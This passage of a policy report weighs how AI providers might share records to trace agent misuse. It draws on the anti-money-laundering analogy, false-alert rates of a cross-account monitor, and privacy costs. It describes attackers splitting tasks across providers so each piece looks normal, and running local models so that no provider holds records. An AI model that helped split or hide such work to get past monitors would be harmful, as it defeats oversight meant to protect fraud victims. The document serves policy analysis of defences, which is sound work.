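| Privacy | One office collects reports about many innocent people | Rivals learn about one another's customers | Companies mostly learn about matches, with some risk of leaks |
| Competition law | Low risk, because rivals need not talk to one another | Higher risk, unless rules limit what rivals exchange | Low risk if the results reveal only suspected misuse |
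| Abuse by governments | Highest risk, because officials hold the reports | Lower risk, though officials can demand a company's records | Lower risk, unless officials can choose what to search for |

Companies often cite competition law as an obstacle to sharing information with each other. Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls this a myth, at least for security data, because US competition authorities have long accepted that technical warnings differ from sensitive business information such as prices. That argument works well for a jailbreak or an attacker's internet address, but it is less convincing for a shared list of suspect customers. If six large providers all refused the same person over one mistaken alert, that person could lose access to most of the best models.

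The Internet Governance Project also argues that government clearinghouses have failed to supply timely and useful warnings. Timing matters because agents work quickly. Claude finished one stretch of the GTG-1002 campaign in hours, so even a report filed within 72 hours could have arrived after that work was done.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, published in War on the Rocks, Hersman (2026) proposes a central "AI Threat Fusion Center" where companies and governments could share classified information with each other, with strong protection for civil liberties. Companies lack the secret intelligence that might show which suspicious customers matter, and governments lack the companies' records. But Hersman also describes how little the two sides trust each other. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for more than two weeks over a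 weakness that the company considered narrow. A company may hesitate to volunteer its suspicions to an authority that could use them against it.

Customers have reason to worry as well, because a person's conversations with an AI model can reveal an illness, a legal dispute or a political opinion more plainly than a list of payments would. Governments may also organise some of the chains. Anthropic's September report includes suspected state-sponsored groups and systems built to monitor dissidents, so an international body that passed every report to every government could warn the people behind some of the chains.

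Direct sharing looks like the best first step for tracing a known harm. Suppose the defrauded customer sends Provider Two the false letter and a link to the payment page. Provider Two can look up who ordered the page, then ask other providers whether they have any recent work that mentions the supplier. Provider One would find the letter, the contact list, and the accounts that requested them. Providers would disclose information about a few accounts in one suspected fraud, instead of comparing all their customers. This would require a legal protection like section 314(b), a rule against warning the suspect, and records kept long enough to search. If the customer took six weeks to notice the fraud, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have the relevant records.

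Direct sharing would help much less in discovering a fraud that nobody had reported, because neither provider would have a reason to ask the other. Joint computation could in principle detect such a fraud, but somebody would first have to find a feature that pieces of the same task share and honest jobs do not.

### Models on the attacker's own machine

All three designs depend on companies having records. When a principal runs an openly downloadable model on a private computer, no provider has a record of the requests, so no reporting duty or sharing agreement can produce one.

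If all the commercial providers had combined their records of the BOSSAI operation, they would have had the preparations and a series of refusals, but none of the attacks, because the operation used local models for those. The refusals could still have been valuable, since a person who asks several companies in turn for the same forbidden help looks more suspicious in their combined records than in any one company's.

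This evidence will shrink as local models improve. For now, attackers have a reason to send some of the work to commercial providers because local models are too weak to do all of it. Once a local model can, the remaining records will be on the victim's network and at the businesses the attack has to use, such as the company that hosts the payment page and the bank that receives the money.

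## Whether the money-laundering model works at a bearable cost

Many proposals for tracing chains of AI agents borrow from the anti-money-laundering rules that banks follow, so it matters whether those rules work. US banks have filed reports with the government under the Bank Secrecy Act for about half a century, so there is a long record of what the reports achieve and cost.

### Reports filed and reports used

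According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), US firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions that fiscal year. These are the most reliable figures in the debate because every report goes to the same office.

It is harder to tell how many reports anyone uses. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. Including reports opened there, agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's reports in 2023. Cash reports are routine, so a low share is no surprise. Suspicious activity reports probably get more attention, but perhaps not much more. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) states that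 fewer than half of Denmark's more than 80,000 such reports in 2023 received any follow-up.

US agencies searched the reports 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, but a search does not show that a report helped. Figures on investigations are more informative. The IRS (2026), the US tax authority, says that 11.7% of its new criminal investigations began with one of these reports. Almost 89% involved a main suspect with at least one report on file, but that is weaker evidence, since a restaurant owner suspected of tax evasion would have cash reports on file anyway. FinCEN links the reports to 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

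Investigators value the reports. In FinCEN's latest survey, 91% of users said the data helped detect and deter crime. About 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may make the results less useful. GAO had already questioned the surveys from 2018 to 2022, which had response rates of only 2 to 10%.

### What the system costs and recovers

Axelsen and colleagues put worldwide spending on financial-crime compliance at more than $200 billion in 2023. The figure comes from industry research, some of it by a company that sells compliance services. Nobody knows how much banks would have spent on fraud prevention without the rules.

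Estimates of how compliance spending is divided also differ. Axelsen and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the cost to checking customers. A GAO study of 11 US institutions, summarised in Reg Report's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020), attributed 29% to verifying identities and 28% to reporting. The two studies probably define the tasks differently, but identity checks are a major expense in both.

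One suspicious activity report takes about two hours to prepare, so 4.8 million reports a year take 9.6 million hours, the work of roughly 5,300 full-time staff. This excludes the monitoring that produced the suspicions.

The share of criminal money that authorities recover is the least certain figure, because it depends on an estimate of how much criminals earn. *Simulating and Classifying Behavior in Adversarial Environments Based on Action-State Traces* (Borrajo, Veloso and Shah, 2020) cites a Europol estimate of less than 1% for Europe. A well-known critic of the anti-money-laundering system puts the worldwide share at about a tenth of that.

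### Pol's argument

Ronald Pol, a critic of the model, asks in the title of his 2020 paper whether anti-money laundering is the world's least effective policy experiment. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his central calculation. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties. Businesses therefore spend over $100 for every dollar recovered, and Pol asks whether legitimate companies are the rules' real target.

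Pol describes these estimates as "applying a broad brush", but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. If authorities recovered ten times as much, compliance would still cost ten times what they recovered.

Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) also points out that the anti-money-laundering system was originally meant to prevent serious crime, but the people who run it never set a measurable target for doing so. After 30 years, they cannot show whether it has succeeded.

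Defenders reply that seizures are the wrong measure. Seizure figures would not capture deterrence, because a crime that never happens leaves no money to seize, or the value of a bank record that helps convict a drug trafficker whose money is gone. Ferwerda (2018) found that European officials and prosecutors disagreed about the policy's purpose. Some wanted to reduce crime, others to confiscate assets, and others to comply with international standards. If the purpose is not to recover money, Pol's calculation cannot settle whether the policy works.

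The claim that the controls deter laundering is plausible but lacks support. If they made laundering riskier, launderers would probably charge more for it. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) finds no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Axelsen and colleagues cite an estimate that laundering costs criminals only about 3% in fees and losses.

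There is better evidence that the system helps investigators. Nazzari and Reuter think it works poorly overall but accept that it aids enforcement against criminal enterprises. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) found that the Financial Action Task Force's assessments of each country's controls raised detection of laundering cases by 31% but had no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) also conclude that the system seems far from effective, but concede that its effects are hard to measure.

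Based on this record, a similar system for AI agents might help investigators build a case against someone who split a task, but there is little reason to expect it to make task-splitting less common.

Speed seems to matter a great deal in recovering stolen money. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program asks foreign authorities to freeze funds soon after a victim reports a theft. In fiscal 2025, it received reports of $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million, about 26% of the reported total. These cases are atypical because each began with a victim who had noticed the loss. But about half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a supplier or colleague to redirect a payment. The invoice fraud described earlier is a crime of this kind, so its victim might recover more by reporting it quickly than general monitoring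 would save.

### Why banks report too much

A bank can face a large penalty for missing a launderer, but pays almost nothing for reporting an innocent customer. Let *p* be the chance that staying silent leads to a penalty, *F* the size of the penalty and *c* the cost of a report. A bank that only wants to limit its own costs files a report whenever

$$pF > c.$$

If a report costs $100 in staff time and the penalty is $1 million, the bank reports any customer with more than one chance in 10,000 of causing trouble. The economist Előd Takáts compared the result to crying wolf, since investigators who receive thousands of weak reports may overlook the strong one. Borrajo and colleagues cite this work when describing banks' bias towards raising alerts. Jensen and Iosifidis note that more than 98% of a bank's internal alarms can be false, and that bank officers have to review them all.

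Cannabis businesses are an extreme example. Federal law has required US banks to file reports on them, even in states that allow the trade. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) says that roughly 80% of these reports flag no suspicious activity and note only that the customer is in the cannabis business.

Another 13% of the reports record that the bank ended the relationship. Closing an account can be the cheapest way to deal with a risky customer. If a small money-transfer shop earns a bank $300 a year but costs $500 to check, the bank saves money by dropping it even if nobody there has done anything wrong, and the shop bears nearly all the cost of that mistake.

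Customers have often struggled to learn why a bank closed their accounts, because banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret. In September 2026, US regulators clarified that this secrecy covers the report and not the facts behind it. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains that a bank may tell a customer that a closure relates to suspected fraud, or ask where some money came from, as long as it does not reveal whether it filed a report.

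### Recent reforms

In another US reform, FinCEN (2025) announced guidance on suspicious activity reports as part of an effort to "de-prioritize low-value activity". Under the guidance, also published by the credit union regulator NCUA (2025), a bank need not document a decision not to file a report, so it has one less reason to file just to be safe.

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed that a bank with a properly designed programme should generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). In the formula above, this would lower the expected penalty for a single missed case, so the bank would have less reason to report everything. FinCEN still imposes large penalties for serious violations. In August, it imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services, its largest against a securities broker under the Bank Secrecy Act.

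The United States is also loosening its checks on company owners. In August, FinCEN made permanent the exemption that spares domestic companies from reporting their owners, which leaves investigators with less information about who controls a company. In November, it proposed to write into its rules that banks need not verify a company's owners again for each new account, which would remove repetition, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

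Raising the reporting thresholds would save more work. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation. GAO calculates that this adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014. But investigators use some of the reports of smaller amounts. The IRS says that in nearly half of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect had a cash report for less than $20,000.

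The European Union has concentrated on making its rules uniform. A package adopted in 2024 will apply one detailed regulation in every member state from July 2027. A new authority in Frankfurt is due to start directly supervising about 40 of the riskiest cross-border firms in 2028. The regulation also caps cash payments to businesses at €10,000 and lets firms form partnerships to share information about suspicious customers.

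### A million conversations

AI providers have no comparable record, but test results give some idea of how many false alerts they would face. In the harder test by Brown and colleagues, the monitor that compares activity across accounts caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly interrupted 1.47% of harmless conversations. Suppose that a provider runs it on a million harmless conversations and 50 harmful campaigns:

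$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0147 = 14{,}700 \text{ false alerts}$$

$$50 \times 0.658 \approx 33 \text{ campaigns caught}$$

If each caught campaign produces one alert, only about one alert in 450 is correct, compared with one in 50 at a bank where 98% of alarms are false. At ten minutes each, reviewing the provider's alerts would take about 2,450 hours, well over a year of one person's work. A service that handled a billion harmless conversations would have 14.7 million false alerts.

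A second review, like the one a bank's officers do, can remove many false alerts. The table shows the effect of three hypothetical reviewers. Stricter reviewers dismiss more false alerts but also more real cases.

| Reviewer | False alerts wrongly confirmed | Real cases recognised | Harmless conversations still flagged | Campaigns still caught | Confirmed alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
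| None | – | – | 14,700 | 33 | 0.2% |
| Lenient | 10% | 95% | 1,470 | 31 | 2% |
| Careful | 1% | 90% | 147 | 30 | 17% |
| Strict | 0.1% | 70% | 15 | 23 | 61% |

The careful reviewer would give investigators about 177 cases, a manageable number, of which roughly one in six would be real. But a reviewer that good may be hard to find. The 1.47% rate already includes the monitor's own review by a language model, and a similar model would probably repeat many of the same mistakes. To do much better, a reviewer would need new evidence, such as payment details or a complaint from a victim.

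The monitor's rates in this example also come from a test with very different traffic. Brown and colleagues simulated 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If each of the 50 campaigns here consists of five conversations, there are 4,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so misuse is 40 times rarer. The monitor's advantage over a standard monitor narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and it may catch fewer than 33 campaigns here. Its false-positive rate could also rise or fall, since real customers do different work from the simulated ones.

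A provider could also catch a campaign without finding its organiser. A single refused request counted as a catch in the test, so the provider might hold only one piece of the campaign, from one account.

### What ordinary users would pay

When a provider compares accounts, someone may read a user's conversation because of what a stranger did. If the monitor in the example attached five related conversations to each of its 14,700 false alerts, having people review them all could expose up to 73,500 more conversations. Some of those would appear in several reviews, but the users would have no way of knowing. A provider could reduce this loss of privacy by removing names and showing reviewers only short passages, though a short passage may not reveal a split task.

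False alerts would also affect some users more than others, probably security professionals most of all. Suppose that one harmless conversation in 100 is legitimate security work and that half of the false alerts occur in those conversations. The monitor would then interrupt 7,350 of these 10,000 conversations, or about 74%. The service could therefore be nearly useless to some customers even with an average false-alert rate of 1.47%. Wrongly blocking security professionals could also leave other people's systems exposed by delaying their work.

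Verified access for security firms would help, but it would impose a different burden on people without the right documents, who might include refugees, people who share a home without a lease in their own name, and independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them. Banking has the same problem, and US law makes it a goal of anti-money-laundering policy to extend financial services to people who lack them while keeping criminals out. A provider that demanded a passport for every chatbot account would exclude many harmless people but only inconvenience a few criminals, who could buy a false identity. Asking for documents only when a customer wants a sensitive capability, or when other evidence has raised suspicion, would spare most users.

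### How an AI provider differs from a bank

An AI provider has an important advantage over a bank because it can stop a task midway. An agent may need dozens of steps to finish a task, and the provider handles each request. A bank that discovers a fraud after the transfer has to try to recover the money, and even FinCEN's rapid response programme froze only half of the losses victims reported.

A provider can also read the work, not just the amounts, which should make false alerts easier to dismiss. This helps less when a task has been split so that each piece looks normal.

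AI could make reviews cheaper too. Axelsen and colleagues built a prototype in which agents investigate suspicious transactions and prepare reports for a new financial company. They tried it on data from OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, where simple rules raised 3,055,724 alerts from 816,227 transactions. At two hours per alert, no human team could review that many. But cheaper reviews do not make the alerts better, and a company that can process millions of weak alerts has less reason to improve its rules.

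Banks have a much better idea than AI providers of what to look for. FinCEN published 12 alerts, advisories and studies of criminal methods in fiscal 2025, on subjects from oil smuggling to deepfake fraud. AI providers have a few threat reports and no agreed list of patterns that suggest a task has been split. Without such a list, two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same customer, and neither could easily show a regulator that its choice was reasonable.

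US law also generally protects banks from customer lawsuits over suspicious activity reports. No equivalent law protects an AI provider that reports a customer it suspects of splitting a task, so the provider may prefer to close the account quietly. The principal could then take the remaining pieces to a competitor, and an innocent customer would lose the service without an investigation that might have cleared them.

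If lawmakers created such protection and also required reports, they would need to avoid the incentives that led banks to report too much. Automation could strengthen those incentives. If an AI system cut the cost of preparing a report from $100 to $1, it would be worthwhile to report a customer with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 million penalty. Penalizing providers for systemic failures rather than for each missed case would weaken that incentive. So would requiring a trained person to read each case before the provider reports it, because that would add to the cost of each report.
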